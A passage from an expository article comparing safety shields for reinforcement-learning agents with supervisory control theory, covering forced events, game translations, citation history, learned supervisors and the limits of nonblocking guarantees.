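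The option to wait matters even more. If the designer removes it, the shield has no safe action to allow in B, F and G. In B, for example, machine 1 is already busy and machine 2 has no part to take. These states become losing, and so does A, because its only safe action was *start 1*, which can lead to B. In the end no winning state remains, so no shield exists. The supervisor avoids this problem because in B it can forbid *start 2* and let the plant run until machine 1 finishes.

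### Forced events

When the shield's list contains only one action, as in D, the agent must take it, so the list is effectively a command. The nearest counterpart is a supervisor that can force events. After each string, such a supervisor in Reniers and Cai's theory outputs one of two kinds of set:

Σ<sub>u</sub> ∪ Σ′<sub>c</sub> or Σ′<sub>f</sub>.

The first is an ordinary set of permitted events, with all the uncontrollable events and some controllable ones. The second contains only forcible events, and the supervisor can use it only when at least one of those events is possible.

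Suppose *start 2* is forcible. In D, the supervisor can then force machine 2 to start before machine 1 finishes, so it can keep D, as the game does. It also permits *start 1* in C, which the original game forbids, because it can force *start 2* immediately afterwards. The agent in the game has to wait for the next round, and machine 1 may finish before then.

| Model of the line | States kept, out of 8 | May machine 1 start in C? |
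|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that only forbids events | 6 | No |
| Supervisor that can also force *start 2* | 7 | Yes |
| Game with *wait* | 7 | No |
| Game with *wait*, in which a machine needs more than one round | 7 | Yes |
| Game without *wait* | 0 | No |

Reniers and Cai prove that, even with forcing, a single maximally permissive supervisor still exists when the supervisor observes every event, and they give an algorithm that computes it. They also recall an older argument that forcing is only a modelling question, because an engineer can transform the plant and then apply the ordinary procedure. However, the transformed plant may have more states, and the transformation works on the whole state space instead of the separate components that engineers usually model.

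Tong and Cai (2026) argue in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* that forcing is often the more realistic assumption. A controller that changes a traffic light from red to green commands the change rather than permitting it. Most actions in reinforcement learning are also commands. When the agent chooses "north", the drone's motors carry out the choice, and in the game they are assumed to do so before the environment responds.

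### Post-shields

When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action, it makes a particular event happen, so it resembles a forcing supervisor. However, a forced event in Reniers and Cai's theory overrides every other event that could happen next, including uncontrollable ones. A post-shield overrides only the agent and does not restrict how the environment then responds.

The replacements do not change what the shielded system can do. The agent and the replacement rule can be treated as a single agent that always chooses from the pre-shield's list, so the system can do nothing that the pre-shield would have prevented. Conversely, an agent that proposes only actions on the list never triggers a replacement, so everything the pre-shield allows remains possible.

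A post-shield is therefore a supervisor with a small controller attached. Any theorem about which rules a supervisor can enforce in the turn-taking plant also applies to post-shields. But supervisory control theory does not cover which safe action should replace an unsafe one, or how the replacement affects learning.

### Turning a supervisory control problem into a game

The methods for computing shields come from *reactive synthesis*, a branch of computer science that constructs controllers automatically from logical specifications, usually by treating the controller and its environment as opponents in a game. Ehlers and colleagues connected the two fields by translating the basic supervisory control problem into such a game:

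1. Combine the plant with the specification, so that the only remaining requirement is nonblocking. Ehlers and colleagues prove that the best supervisor then needs to know only the current state of the combined automaton.
2. In each state x, let the controller choose a controllable event that is possible there, or an extra move ⊥, which means "no controllable event".
3. Let the environment respond. If the controller chose the event c, the environment may carry out c or any uncontrollable event that is possible in x. If the controller chose ⊥, only an uncontrollable event can happen, and if there is none, the game stays in x.
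4. Require that the game can reach a marked state from every state it can get into.

A strategy in this game must always leave the controller at least one move, and may leave several. Ehlers and colleagues prove that the maximally permissive supervisor and the maximally permissive strategy determine each other. The supervisor permits c in state x exactly when the strategy leaves the move c open there. If the combined automaton has n states and m controllable events, the game has n(m + 2) states, so the translation takes polynomial time.

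This game removes both differences that appeared on the production line. The move ⊥ serves as *wait*, so the controller always has a move. The environment can also preempt the controller's choice with an uncontrollable event. In state D, the controller can choose *start 2*, but the environment can play *finish 1* instead, so D is a losing state and the game keeps the same six states as the supervisor.

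If every allowed string counts as a completed task, the fourth step adds nothing, and the result is an ordinary safety game. In this game, ⊥ is always the safest move, because any event that can follow it can also follow every other move. A state is therefore lost exactly when an uncontrollable event can lead from it to a lost state. The supervisor's procedure deletes states by the same rule, so a program that solves safety games for shields could also compute this kind of supervisor.

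When only some states are marked, the nonblocking requirement goes beyond an ordinary safety game, in which the controller only has to avoid bad states forever. For example, if only the landed states are marked, a drone that circles without ever being able to land violates nonblocking, but it wins the safety game as long as it never hits anything.

### Processes that never end

Ehlers and colleagues' translation concerns finite strings. *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2019) compares the two fields for infinite sequences of events, where a specification can also require something to happen again and again.

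Supervisory control and reactive synthesis make different demands on a controller. Reactive synthesis with assumptions about the environment typically states a problem as an implication, in which the controller must provide its guarantee if the environment meets the assumptions. A controller can satisfy the implication by making the assumptions fail. For example, suppose a coffee machine must keep making coffee if customers keep pressing the button. A controller that permanently locks the button satisfies this specification without making any coffee. Supervisory control rules out such solutions by requiring that the plant and the supervisor always remain able to meet their own requirements.

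Schmuck and colleagues show that methods from supervisory control can solve the reactive synthesis problem, and that the resulting controllers do not prevent the assumptions from being met. They also identify three classes of plants for which reactive synthesis solves the supervisory control problem. Outside these classes, reactive synthesis may return a controller that prevents the assumptions from being met.

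The algorithms reflect this difference. Both use nested loops that add or remove states until nothing changes. For the specifications that Schmuck and colleagues study, reactive synthesis needs three levels of loops and supervisory control needs four. The extra loop keeps the controller from defeating the assumptions. Schmuck and colleagues point out that this property can't be expressed by any *ω-regular* specification, the standard class for infinite sequences, so adding a clause to the specification would not replace the extra loop.

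For one class of plants, both algorithms reduce to the same two-level algorithm. In these plants, inputs and outputs alternate, and an infinite sequence is possible whenever all its finite prefixes are possible. The abstraction behind a shield has both properties, because labels alternate with actions and the abstraction can rule out a sequence only at some finite step.

A shield also cannot win by forcing the environment to violate its assumptions, provided that its abstraction is conservative. The real environment always responds to an action in some way, and a conservative abstraction allows every real response, so the agent cannot force the environment out of the abstraction.

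### Two tools on the same problems

*Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (Ramezani, Krook and colleagues, 2019) models two problems in both TuLiP, a reactive synthesis tool, and Supremica, a supervisory control tool. The first is a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last stick loses. The first player can win by taking two sticks and then, after the second player moves, taking enough to leave one. This is the only winning strategy, and both tools found it.

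Supremica has no built-in support for turns, so Ramezani and colleagues added an automaton that alternates between the players and made the second player's moves uncontrollable. They marked only the state in which no sticks remain and it is the first player's turn, so the second player must have taken the last stick. They explain that with other marked states, the first player could avoid losing by refusing to move. Marking only this state prevents that, in the same way that marking can make a supervisor offer an action at every step.

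In the second problem, a self-driving car shares a circular two-lane road with a human-driven car. The road has 30 positions, each car can move 0, 1 or 2 positions at a time, and the cars must stay more than 2 positions apart when they are in the same lane. TuLiP's controller allows the self-driving car exactly one behaviour for each sequence of moves by the other car, but Supremica's supervisor often allows several moves. Ramezani and colleagues explain that supervisory control tools generally produce all winning strategies, while reactive synthesis tools produce only one.

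A pre-shield is computed by solving the kind of game used in reactive synthesis, but it allows every safe move, as a supervisor does. A shield that allowed only one winning strategy would be just as safe, but it would leave the agent nothing to learn.

The driving problem also shows that the car's behavior depends on what chooses among the permitted moves. Without a requirement to make progress, TuLiP's controller kept the car parked at its starting position forever. Supremica's supervisor permits the car to stay parked or drive, so a learner rewarded for covering distance could choose to drive.

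### Which shields are supervisors

A pre-shield meets the full definition of a supervisor if it lists exactly the actions that stay inside the winning region of a safety game. The water-tank shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is an example. Its plant consists of the tank and an agent that may open or close the valve once per second, after which the water level changes. Translating the shield into a supervisor does not depend on the agent's learning algorithm or reward.

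The hardware shields that Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015 fit the definition of a supervisor less well. They are post-shields that also limit how many steps in a row they may depart from the circuit's outputs. Checking this limit requires comparing what the circuit proposed with what the shield let through. An ordinary specification covers only events that happen, so an engineer would have to add the proposals to the plant as separate events.

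Shields that accept a small probability of a violation are not supervisors in Ramadge and Wonham's sense, because Ramadge and Wonham's theory has no probabilities. If the accepted risk is zero over the whole future, however, the calculation depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. It is then a safety game again, and the resulting pre-shield is a supervisor.

Some newer shields enforce rules that go beyond safety. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields for ω-regular rules, which can require, for example, that a robot keep returning to its charging station. Supervisory control also has a branch for such rules, but in both fields a single least restrictive solution may not exist. Ehlers and colleagues show why with a plant that can move back and forth between two states before going on to a third, which it must eventually reach. A controller can limit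 the plant to any fixed number of round trips, and a higher limit gives the plant more freedom. But a controller with no limit allows the plant to go back and forth forever and never reach the third state.

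## Did shielding researchers recognise the correspondence?

Shielding researchers did not at first note the correspondence in print. Neither the 2015 paper that introduced shields nor the 2017 paper that applied them to learning cites any work on supervisory control, although Rüdiger Ehlers, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had already co-written the formal comparison of supervisory control and reactive synthesis. In 2025 two of the inventors of shields wrote that shielding fits within supervisory control theory. By then several control engineers had combined supervisors with reinforcement learning, some without mentioning shields.

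### What the papers on shields cite

Bloem and colleagues list 20 references in their 2015 paper, none of them from supervisory control. They cite Schneider (2000), Ligatti and colleagues (2009) and Falcone and colleagues (2012) for earlier methods of enforcing rules on running programs, which they reject for hardware. Most of the other references concern model checking, reactive synthesis, software tools and test problems.

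The 2017 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues has 24 references and discusses two bodies of research, which they call "complementing yet mostly isolated". One is safe exploration in reinforcement learning, including methods in which a human teacher advises the learner; they suggest thinking of a shield as a teacher who steps in only when necessary. The other is the use of formal methods to compute controllers that are correct by construction. Supervisory control would have fitted in the second group, but no reference is by Ramadge or Wonham or has supervisory control in its title. The closest is a 1999 paper by Henzinger and Kopke on controlling hybrid automata, which combine discrete states with continuous quantities. Ehlers and colleagues count a 1997 paper by the same two authors among computer scientists' contributions to supervisory control. The shorter conference version, published in 2018,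 has 21 references, and again none is on supervisory control.

The November 2025 review article by Könighofer and colleagues acknowledged the correspondence. Two of its authors, Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, had also worked on the 2015 and 2017 papers. The article lists supervisory control among the techniques for computing shields, along with reactive synthesis, theorem proving and model checking. It then states that shielding "can be interpreted in the general framework of supervisory control theory", in which a high-level controller (the shield) may disable some actions of lower-level controllers (the learning agent). Both passages cite Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper.

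This is clear but brief. Könighofer and colleagues do not spell out the correspondence or mention any theorem that shield builders could use. Their description also suits pre-shields better than post-shields. For partial observation and multi-agent systems, they cite only work from outside supervisory control, although supervisory control researchers have studied both for decades. They also do not discuss whether the older theory influenced shields. They do say that Fulton and Platzer introduced a similar idea independently. That method, "justified speculative control", relies on a theorem prover and works in continuous settings.

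Other researchers trace shielding to different origins. Brorholt and colleagues credit Bloem and colleagues with the term "shielding" and point to a similar concept in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. *Follow the STARs*, from May 2025, traces shielding to work on monitoring running programs and to "formal supervision of feedback control software in engineering". The quoted phrase would fit Ramadge and Wonham's theory but does not name it.

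The three early papers have overlapping authors, so their reference lists are evidence about one research group rather than the whole field. These authors may also have known about supervisory control without citing it.

### A separate line of descent

Shielding researchers could draw on their own tradition, reactive synthesis. Ehlers and colleagues trace it back to 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church proposed automatically translating formal requirements into a working system. Büchi and Landweber (1969) and Rabin (1972) addressed the problem mathematically, but their results seemed far from practical use.

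In the late 1980s, several researchers noticed a flaw in the usual approach to synthesis, which extracted a system from a proof that its specification can be satisfied. Such a proof is not enough for a system with inputs. For example, some sequences of events satisfy the rule "the lamp is on now exactly if someone will press the button in the next second", but no controller can guarantee it, because the controller would have to predict the button press. Pnueli and Rosner, Abadi and colleagues, and Dill argued in 1989 that synthesis should instead be treated as a game against the environment, in which a correct system is a winning strategy. Abadi and colleagues called a specification *realizable* if such a strategy exists.

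Ramadge and Wonham had dealt with the same obstacle two years earlier. Both groups had found that a designer cannot just choose a good sequence of events when something else controls part of it. Computer scientists called that part the input, and control engineers called it the uncontrollable events. For rules that concern only safety, a realizable specification corresponds roughly to one whose largest controllable part is not empty.

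Bloem and colleagues place their shields in the computer-science tradition. They cite Church, Büchi and Landweber, Rabin, and Pnueli and Rosner, and refer to a survey of infinite games for the method of solving a safety game. Their motive also came from that tradition, because reactive synthesis needs a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself, whereas a shield needs only the few most important rules. They also wanted to protect circuits containing other companies' components, whose internal design the buyer cannot inspect, and to simplify certification, since an inspector could certify the shield instead of the whole circuit.

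The move from shielding circuits to shielding learning agents also had a precedent. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 2015 paper by Wen, Ehlers and Topcu on "correct-by-synthesis" reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues first compute a correct strategy that allows several actions. Reinforcement learning then narrows it down to the behaviour that performs best, without knowing the performance measure in advance. This is very close to a pre-shield, and Ehlers and Topcu went on to co-write the 2017 shielding paper with Alshiekh. Junges and colleagues (2016) used a similar method for probabilistic systems.

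Alshiekh and colleagues name two advantages of shields over this earlier work. Unlike the method of Wen and colleagues, shields can be combined with function approximation, such as a neural network. They also need only a coarse model of whatever affects safety, so the amount of computation needed to build a shield does not depend on the rest of the environment.

The two traditions were never fully separate. Thistle and Wonham studied control problems in temporal logic, the computer scientists' specification language, as early as 1986. Work in the other direction followed in the 1990s. Oura, Ushio and Sakakibara (2021), in *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, point out that Asarin, Maler and Pnueli used a safety game in 1994 to compute a permissive supervisor for systems with timing. Pnueli had also helped to recast synthesis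 as a game in 1989. Researchers had therefore used the central calculation behind a shield to compute supervisors some twenty years before shields existed. Ehlers and colleagues still wrote that the two communities had studied their problems "largely separately".

### Reinvented, inherited or left uncited?

The documents do not establish whether the 2015 paper's four authors knew about supervisory control when they developed their shield. None of them worked on the formal comparison. Supervisory control was also not an obvious place to look for help, because their shield had no model of a plant and corrected a circuit's outputs instead of forbidding events. Even if they did not know about it, "reinvention" would still be misleading, because they used a decades-old game-solving method and cited its sources.

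Ehlers, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, already knew both supervisory control and reactive synthesis in detail, so ignorance cannot explain the omission for the whole team. He, Lafortune and colleagues had compared the two theories in *Bridging the Gap between Supervisory Control and Reactive Synthesis* (2014). They presented the first version at a workshop in May 2014 and submitted the full version that July. It appeared online in March 2016, more than a year before the preprint on shielded learning.

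Supervisory control may even have influenced shields through Ehlers. To match reactive synthesis with supervisory control, Ehlers and colleagues had to require a maximally permissive strategy instead of any single winning one, and a pre-shield needs the same change. But the idea may also have come from elsewhere. The 2015 hardware shields already had to interfere as little as possible, and computer scientists were studying permissive controllers for probabilistic systems at about the same time.

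The 2017 authors have not publicly explained why they left out the older theory. Limited space could explain its absence from the short conference version, but the longer preprint leaves it out too. They may simply have cited the tradition their methods came from, which their readers would know.

Parallel descent therefore best explains the method itself. Shields came from Church's problem by way of games, and supervisors came from control theory, with occasional contact between the two. At least one of the 2017 paper's authors also knew of the connection, but did not cite it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but they do not tell readers that this property is the counterpart of maximal permissiveness, about which control engineers had been proving theorems for thirty years.

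### Supervisors that learn

The control engineers Ramadge and Wonham noted in their 1989 survey that some supervisor problems can be recast as Markov decision problems, the kind that reinforcement learning solves. Yamasaki and Ushio later used reinforcement learning to find a supervisor that observes only some of the events (2003) and several supervisors that work together (2005).

Oura and colleagues, including the same Ushio, explain the main weakness of that approach. At each state the learner chooses a *control pattern*, a set of permitted events, and the number of possible patterns doubles with each additional controllable event. The 2021 method avoids this by learning only about patterns that contain all the uncontrollable events and at most one controllable event. When ten controllable events and at least one uncontrollable event are possible, this reduces the number of patterns from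 1,024 to 11.

In their model, the supervisor chooses a pattern ξ in state s, and chance does the rest. The probability of moving to state s′ is

P(s′ | s, ξ) = Σ<sub>e∈ξ</sub> P<sub>E</sub>(e | s, ξ) P<sub>T</sub>(s′ | s, e),

where P<sub>E</sub> is the probability that event e occurs when the supervisor permits the events in ξ, and P<sub>T</sub> is the probability that e then leads to s′. The learner therefore has a different role from the one it has in shielding. A shielded agent learns which permitted action to choose, while this supervisor learns which events to permit.

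The learner does not know either probability. It receives a reward of −1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. A pattern has a best possible value of 0 exactly when the supervisor can permit it and still be certain of staying safe, because any chance of reaching an unsafe state makes the expected return negative. The learning algorithm starts by assuming that every pattern in every safe state has the value 0, and tries only patterns for which this is still the case. When an event takes the system out of the region that still looks safe, the algorithm does one of two things:

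- If the event was uncontrollable, it lowers the value of every pattern in the previous state, since no pattern could have prevented the event.
- If the event was controllable, it lowers the value only of the pattern that permitted it.

A state drops out of the region when none of its patterns has the value 0 any more.

This amounts to deleting unsafe states by trial and error. On the production line with two machines and a one-part buffer, for example, the learner would at some point reach state D, where machine 1 is working and the buffer is full. When machine 1 finishes, the buffer overflows. *Finish 1* is uncontrollable, so the learner deletes D. Later the learner permits *start 1* in state C, where the buffer is full and both machines are idle, and the line moves to D. *Start 1* is controllable, so the learner discards only that pattern and keeps C, where it can still permit *start 2*.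 It eventually arrives at the same six states as the computation from a model.

Oura and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the region shrinks to exactly the winning region, provided the learner keeps returning to every remaining state. Inside the region, the finished supervisor permits every event that belongs to some pattern with value 0. Outside it, a second stage of learning finds, for each state, the single pattern that gives the highest probability of reaching the region. The supervisor does not combine several patterns there, because a combination of good plans can be worse than each of them. If one plan reaches safety by going left and another by going right, a system that may do either at every step can wander back and forth.

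Oura and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots in a building with seven rooms. Each robot had to keep returning to its own charging room, and the two could never be in the same room. An uncontrollable event sometimes moved the second robot to an unintended location. To turn the charging requirement into a safety rule, they allowed at most 10 visits to certain undesirable states of the specification automaton. A higher limit allows more behaviour but makes the automaton larger.

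They ran the whole learning process 100 times. The first stage had 4,000 episodes, and within about 2,500 of them the robots were staying inside the estimated region for all 5,000 steps of an episode. Inside the winning region, the learned supervisors came to permit the same events as the correct supervisor. The second stage was less reliable, even with 200,000 episodes. Its result agreed completely with an optimal supervisor in 52 runs, on eight-ninths of the comparison in 38, and on seven-ninths in the other 10.

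Unlike a shield, the method of Oura and colleagues needs no model of the system's dynamics, but it has to enter unsafe states to discover them, while a shield prevents violations from the start. They list combining their method with safe learning methods as future work. Like the 2017 shielding paper, theirs cites Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, but none of its 44 references is about shields.

### A claim to be first

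*Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, by Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), places a supervisor above a learning agent, much like a pre-shield. Its rules, such as "never make two right turns in a row", concern sequences of actions.

Raman and colleagues explain why such rules call for supervisory control. When the aim is to minimise an expected cost, a designer can normally treat a breakdown as one of the random outcomes of an action and include it in the transition probabilities. But if the safety rule itself refers to the breakdown, the model has to represent the breakdown as a separate event that nobody can prevent.

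Raman and colleagues give the example of two robots that share a buffer with room for one item. Robot 1 brings items to the buffer, robot 2 takes them away, and each must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up. Suppose robot 1 picks up an item while the buffer is full, expecting robot 2 to empty it in time. If robot 2 then breaks down, robot 1 may miss its deadline. The rules fail the controllability test because they allow the pick-up, but an uncontrollable event can then cause a violation. Raman and colleagues suggest that the largest controllable part of the rules would stop robot 1 from picking up an item until the buffer is empty. This restriction is not enough if robot 2 can also break down while carrying an item, because robot 2 has the same deadline.

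Their learning method assumes that the rules have already passed the controllability test. An automaton tracks the agent's actions and has one extra state that signals a violation, and at each step the agent may choose only actions that do not lead to that state. Looking one step ahead is enough to prevent violations because, in a controllable specification, no uncontrollable event can break the rule afterwards. The algorithm is a form of Q-learning that keeps a separate table of action values for every combination of the automata's states. This gives the agent the memory it needs, but the number of tables is the product of the automata's sizes.

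In the experiment, an agent on a grid had to collect three items in order and bring them back in as few steps as possible, without making a U-turn. If it accidentally dropped the first item while carrying all three, it had to put down the other two and pick up all three again in order. After 500,000 episodes, the agent completed the task about 95% of the time while still taking occasional random actions, and always completed it optimally once these stopped. Raman and colleagues report no run without the supervisor, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn under supervision, but not whether supervision made learning faster or slower.

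Raman and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is "the first work that bridges" supervisory control theory and reinforcement learning. Earlier publications contradict this. Yamasaki and Ushio named both supervisory control and reinforcement learning in the titles of their 2003 and 2005 papers, and Oura and colleagues published a method for learning supervisors in 2021. Raman and colleagues' nine references include none of these papers and no work on shields.

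It is easier to defend the narrower claim that supervisory control theory adds a test of whether the rules are enforceable exactly as written. Raman and colleagues use the controllability theorem before training to find out whether any policy can obey the rules, and if none can, they use the supremal controllable sublanguage to determine what to enforce. Oura and colleagues instead learn the winning region from experience. The 2017 shielding method does check something similar in advance, because no shield exists if the initial state lies outside the winning region.

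### Learning the best policy under restrictions

Peter Chen's *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) also starts from supervisory control but does cite shielding. Chen asks whether an agent can obey restrictions while it explores and still learn the policy that would be best without them. Q-learning is guaranteed to find that policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so a supervisor that always forbids a particular action in a particular state removes this guarantee.

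Restrictions that depend on past moves may still let a learner try every action in every state. Chen considers a robot on a 4 × 4 grid whose motor may fail if it moves right twice in a row. The supervisor therefore forbids a right move immediately after another. But the robot can reach the same cell by a different path and may then move right from there, so it can try every action in every cell, although not on every visit. Under a stricter rule, the robot may move right only immediately after two upward moves. It can then never move right from the two lowest rows, so it cannot learn the value of doing so.

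Chen proves a necessary and sufficient condition for a restriction to preserve the best policy. Building the supervisor requires no knowledge of the environment, but checking the condition requires the environment to be known and deterministic. Chen suggests using the result where a teacher with a complete model guides a learner, for instance by setting predictable tasks before random ones. The result concerns only what the agent learns. If the best unrestricted policy contains two right moves in a row, the robot could learn it under supervision but not carry it out while supervised.

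According to Chen, this approach is new because earlier methods, including shielding, either always or never forbid an action in a given state. That is not true of all shields. For example, the water-tank shield of Alshiekh and colleagues takes account of when the valve last moved, so it too can forbid an action at one moment and allow it at another, even if the water level is the same.

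## Can a supervisor or shield ensure that a task gets finished?

A robot that never leaves its dock obeys every rule that only forbids behavior, including Chen's rule against two right moves in a row. The nonblocking requirement excludes supervisors that leave the plant stuck partway through a task, so finishing the task always remains possible, but the requirement doesn't guarantee that the plant will finish it.

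### Which completed tasks can a supervisor achieve?

Let L<sub>m</sub> be the set of strings after which the plant has completed a task, and let K be a nonempty subset of L<sub>m</sub> that contains the completions the designer wants. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a nonblocking supervisor can achieve exactly the completions in K if and only if K is controllable and

K̄ ∩ L<sub>m</sub> = K,

where K̄ is again the set of all prefixes of strings in K. If a string in K passes through a completed task on the way, K must contain that shorter string too.

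Ehlers and colleagues show why with a plant in which the event *c* can happen once or twice, and both *c* and *c c* complete a task. Suppose the designer accepts only *c c*. The supervisor has to permit the first *c* to make the second possible, but the plant is then in a state marked as completing a task, and the supervisor cannot unmark it because it can only forbid events.

In practice this condition is easy to meet. Designers usually start with a prefix-closed set of safe strings and let K contain those that complete a task. Every prefix of a string in K is then safe, so any prefix that also completes a task is in K.

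The theorem follows from the version for prefix-closed rules. If K is controllable, some supervisor makes the plant produce exactly the strings in K̄. The completed tasks among these are K̄ ∩ L<sub>m</sub>, which equals K by the extra condition. The supervised plant is nonblocking because each of its strings is a prefix of a string in K. Conversely, if a nonblocking supervisor achieves K, the supervised plant's strings are exactly K̄, so K meets both conditions.

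The factory machine with a budget for one repair shows how the two versions differ. The prefix-closed rule "at most one *repair*" is controllable because it removes only *repair* events, which the supervisor can forbid. Let K be the set of strings that obey this rule and end with the machine idle. The string *start break repair start* is a prefix of a string in K, because the second job may finish. But the machine may instead break down again, and then no continuation is in K. So K is not controllable, and its largest controllable part contains no string with a *start* after the repair.

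### Possible but not certain

Nonblocking rules out deadlock in an unmarked state and *livelock*, in which the plant keeps moving among unmarked states and can never reach a marked one. It still allows the plant to run forever without finishing, as long as a marked state always remains reachable.

Consider a plant that can repeat the event *a* or do *b*, which completes its task. The supervisor can forbid *a*, and the plant always produces one of the permitted events. A supervisor that forbids nothing is nonblocking, because *b* remains possible after any number of repetitions of *a*. It is also maximally permissive, but the plant may repeat *a* forever and never complete its task.

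Suppose the designer now requires that *b* eventually occurs. Let S<sub>n</sub> be the supervisor that permits at most n repetitions of *a*. Every S<sub>n</sub> is correct, but S<sub>n+1</sub> is more permissive, as with the limits on round trips in Ehlers and colleagues' plant.

No maximally permissive supervisor exists. Any correct supervisor must forbid *a* after some number N of repetitions, because otherwise the plant could repeat *a* forever. S<sub>N+1</sub> is strictly more permissive than that supervisor.

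Combining all the correct supervisors works for nonblocking but fails here. Combining S<sub>3</sub> and S<sub>7</sub> gives S<sub>7</sub>, which is correct, but combining all the S<sub>n</sub> gives a supervisor that never forbids *a*.

### Behaviour that never ends

A theory of finite strings cannot represent this failure, because every completed string in the combined behaviour ends in *b*. The only bad behaviour is the infinite sequence *a a a …*. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey therefore includes a theorem about infinite sequences.

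To apply it, let the plant repeat a third event *c* forever after *b*, so that every run is infinite. Let B be the set of infinite sequences the plant can produce, and B′ a nonempty subset that the designer wants. A nonblocking supervisor can achieve exactly B′ if and only if

1. the set of finite beginnings of sequences in B′ is controllable, and
2. B′ is *topologically closed relative to B*, which means that a sequence in B belongs to B′ whenever each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of some sequence in B′.

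The term "closed" comes from a way of measuring distance in which two sequences are close if they first differ late. A closed set contains every sequence in B that its members approach. The sequences *b c c …*, *a b c c …*, *a a b c c …* all contain *b*, but they approach *a a a …*, which does not. So if the plant can produce *a a a …*, the set of all sequences in which *b* occurs is not closed, and no supervisor can achieve exactly that set.

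The second condition is necessary because a supervisor makes each decision after finitely many events. It can exclude an infinite sequence only by forbidding the next event at some point in that sequence. Every finite beginning of *a a a …* is also the beginning of an acceptable sequence, so forbidding *a* at any point would exclude acceptable sequences as well.

Allowing at most n repetitions gives a closed set, which S<sub>n</sub> achieves. Ramadge and Wonham note that combining finitely many achievable sets gives another achievable set, but combining infinitely many may not. But if the specification is closed relative to B, it has a largest controllable part.

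The set B can also express assumptions about the plant, such as that a machine which keeps working eventually finishes. If the designer knows that the plant never repeats *a* forever, B does not contain *a a a …*, and the set of sequences with *b* is closed relative to B. There are then three cases:

| Can the plant repeat *a* forever? | Can the supervisor forbid *a*? | Supervisors that ensure *b* |
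|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Forbidding nothing is enough, so a maximally permissive one exists |
| Yes | Yes | Infinitely many, none of them maximally permissive |
| Yes | No | None |

Schmuck and colleagues work through three similar cases on a four-state plant. In the first, the supervisor relies on the plant to make progress by itself, which they describe as a form of cooperation. The standard algorithm for infinite behaviour is stricter than necessary in this case because it permits a controllable event only if the event brings the plant closer to its goal. It therefore forbids a detour even when the plant would eventually stop taking it.

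They also describe Thistle and Wonham's 1994 method for getting a more permissive supervisor. The designer specifies both the minimum behaviour that the supervisor must allow and the maximum that it may allow. In the example, the minimum might be "up to five repetitions of *a*", where the designer has to choose the number. If the minimum is closed relative to B and lies within what supervisors can achieve, the method produces a supervisor that allows at least that much.

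### When two supervisors block each other

Two supervisors can together prevent a task from being finished, even if each alone keeps it possible to finish. Suppose a robot leaves its dock (*out*) and can return through a left door (*left*) or a right door (*right*). The dock is the only marked state. One supervisor forbids *left* because the floor there is wet, and another forbids *right* because people work there. Each supervisor is nonblocking alone because it leaves the robot one way back. When both run, the robot can leave the dock but can't return.

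Ramadge and Wonham call two languages K₁ and K₂ *nonconflicting* if

K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂ = prefixes of (K₁ ∩ K₂).

Two languages are nonconflicting if, whenever they share a prefix, they also share a complete string that continues it. In the example, K₁ consists of round trips through the right door and K₂ of round trips through the left. They share the prefix *out* but no complete string that begins with it, so they conflict. Ramadge and Wonham prove that two nonblocking supervisors are nonblocking together if and only if the sets of tasks the plant can complete under each are nonconflicting.

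A supervisor computed for both rules together would forbid *out*, though neither separate supervisor does. If *out* is uncontrollable, perhaps because a customer can call the robot, no nonblocking supervisor can enforce both rules. Each rule is still controllable alone, but their intersection is not, because it contains only the empty string and *out* can occur after it.

Shields can have the same problem, even if every rule is a safety rule, because a shield has to leave the agent at least one action. Separate supervisors for prefix-closed rules never conflict, but only because a supervisor may forbid every controllable event and let the plant wait.

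Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank provides an example. Suppose one shield enforces only the limits on the water level, and another only the rule that the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the tank holds 97 litres and the valve has been closed for longer than that, both shields allow the agent to open the valve. One second later the tank may hold 99 litres. The first shield now requires the agent to close the valve, because another second of inflow could cause an overflow. The second requires the agent to keep it open, so no action satisfies both shields.

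Two post-shields in a row would hide the conflict without resolving it. The second would determine the action, so either the valve would switch too soon or the tank could overflow. A single shield for both rules avoids the problem by preventing the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. A designer who keeps the shields separate has to check that their lists of allowed actions share at least one action in every situation the agent can reach under both.

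### Deadlines and exploration

A deadline turns a goal into a safety rule, so an ordinary shield can handle goals such as Könighofer and colleagues' example "every request must be answered within five time units". In the plant with *a* and *b*, setting a deadline means choosing one of the supervisors S<sub>n</sub>. The rule then has a maximally permissive solution, but only because the designer has fixed n. A short deadline forbids useful behaviour, but lengthening it makes the automaton larger. If the environment can cause an unlimited delay, no deadline is enforceable.

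The alternative is to keep the goal reachable and let the agent find it. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. Under certain assumptions, this is enough to ensure arrival. One is that the agent is *ε-greedy*, meaning that it usually takes the action it considers best but picks a random action with probability ε.

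In the plant with *a* and *b*, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 chooses *b* with probability at least 0.05 at every step, even if it prefers *a*. The chance that it has not chosen *b* after 100 steps is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This chance approaches zero as the number of steps grows, so *b* eventually occurs with probability 1, although no fixed number of steps guarantees it.

This argument holds only if the agent keeps exploring and the environment does not work against the agent. Designers often turn exploration off after training, and a trained agent that prefers *a* may then repeat it forever. Random moves will not bring a drone to its destination if an adversary can always block the way.

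### Shields that keep goals achievable

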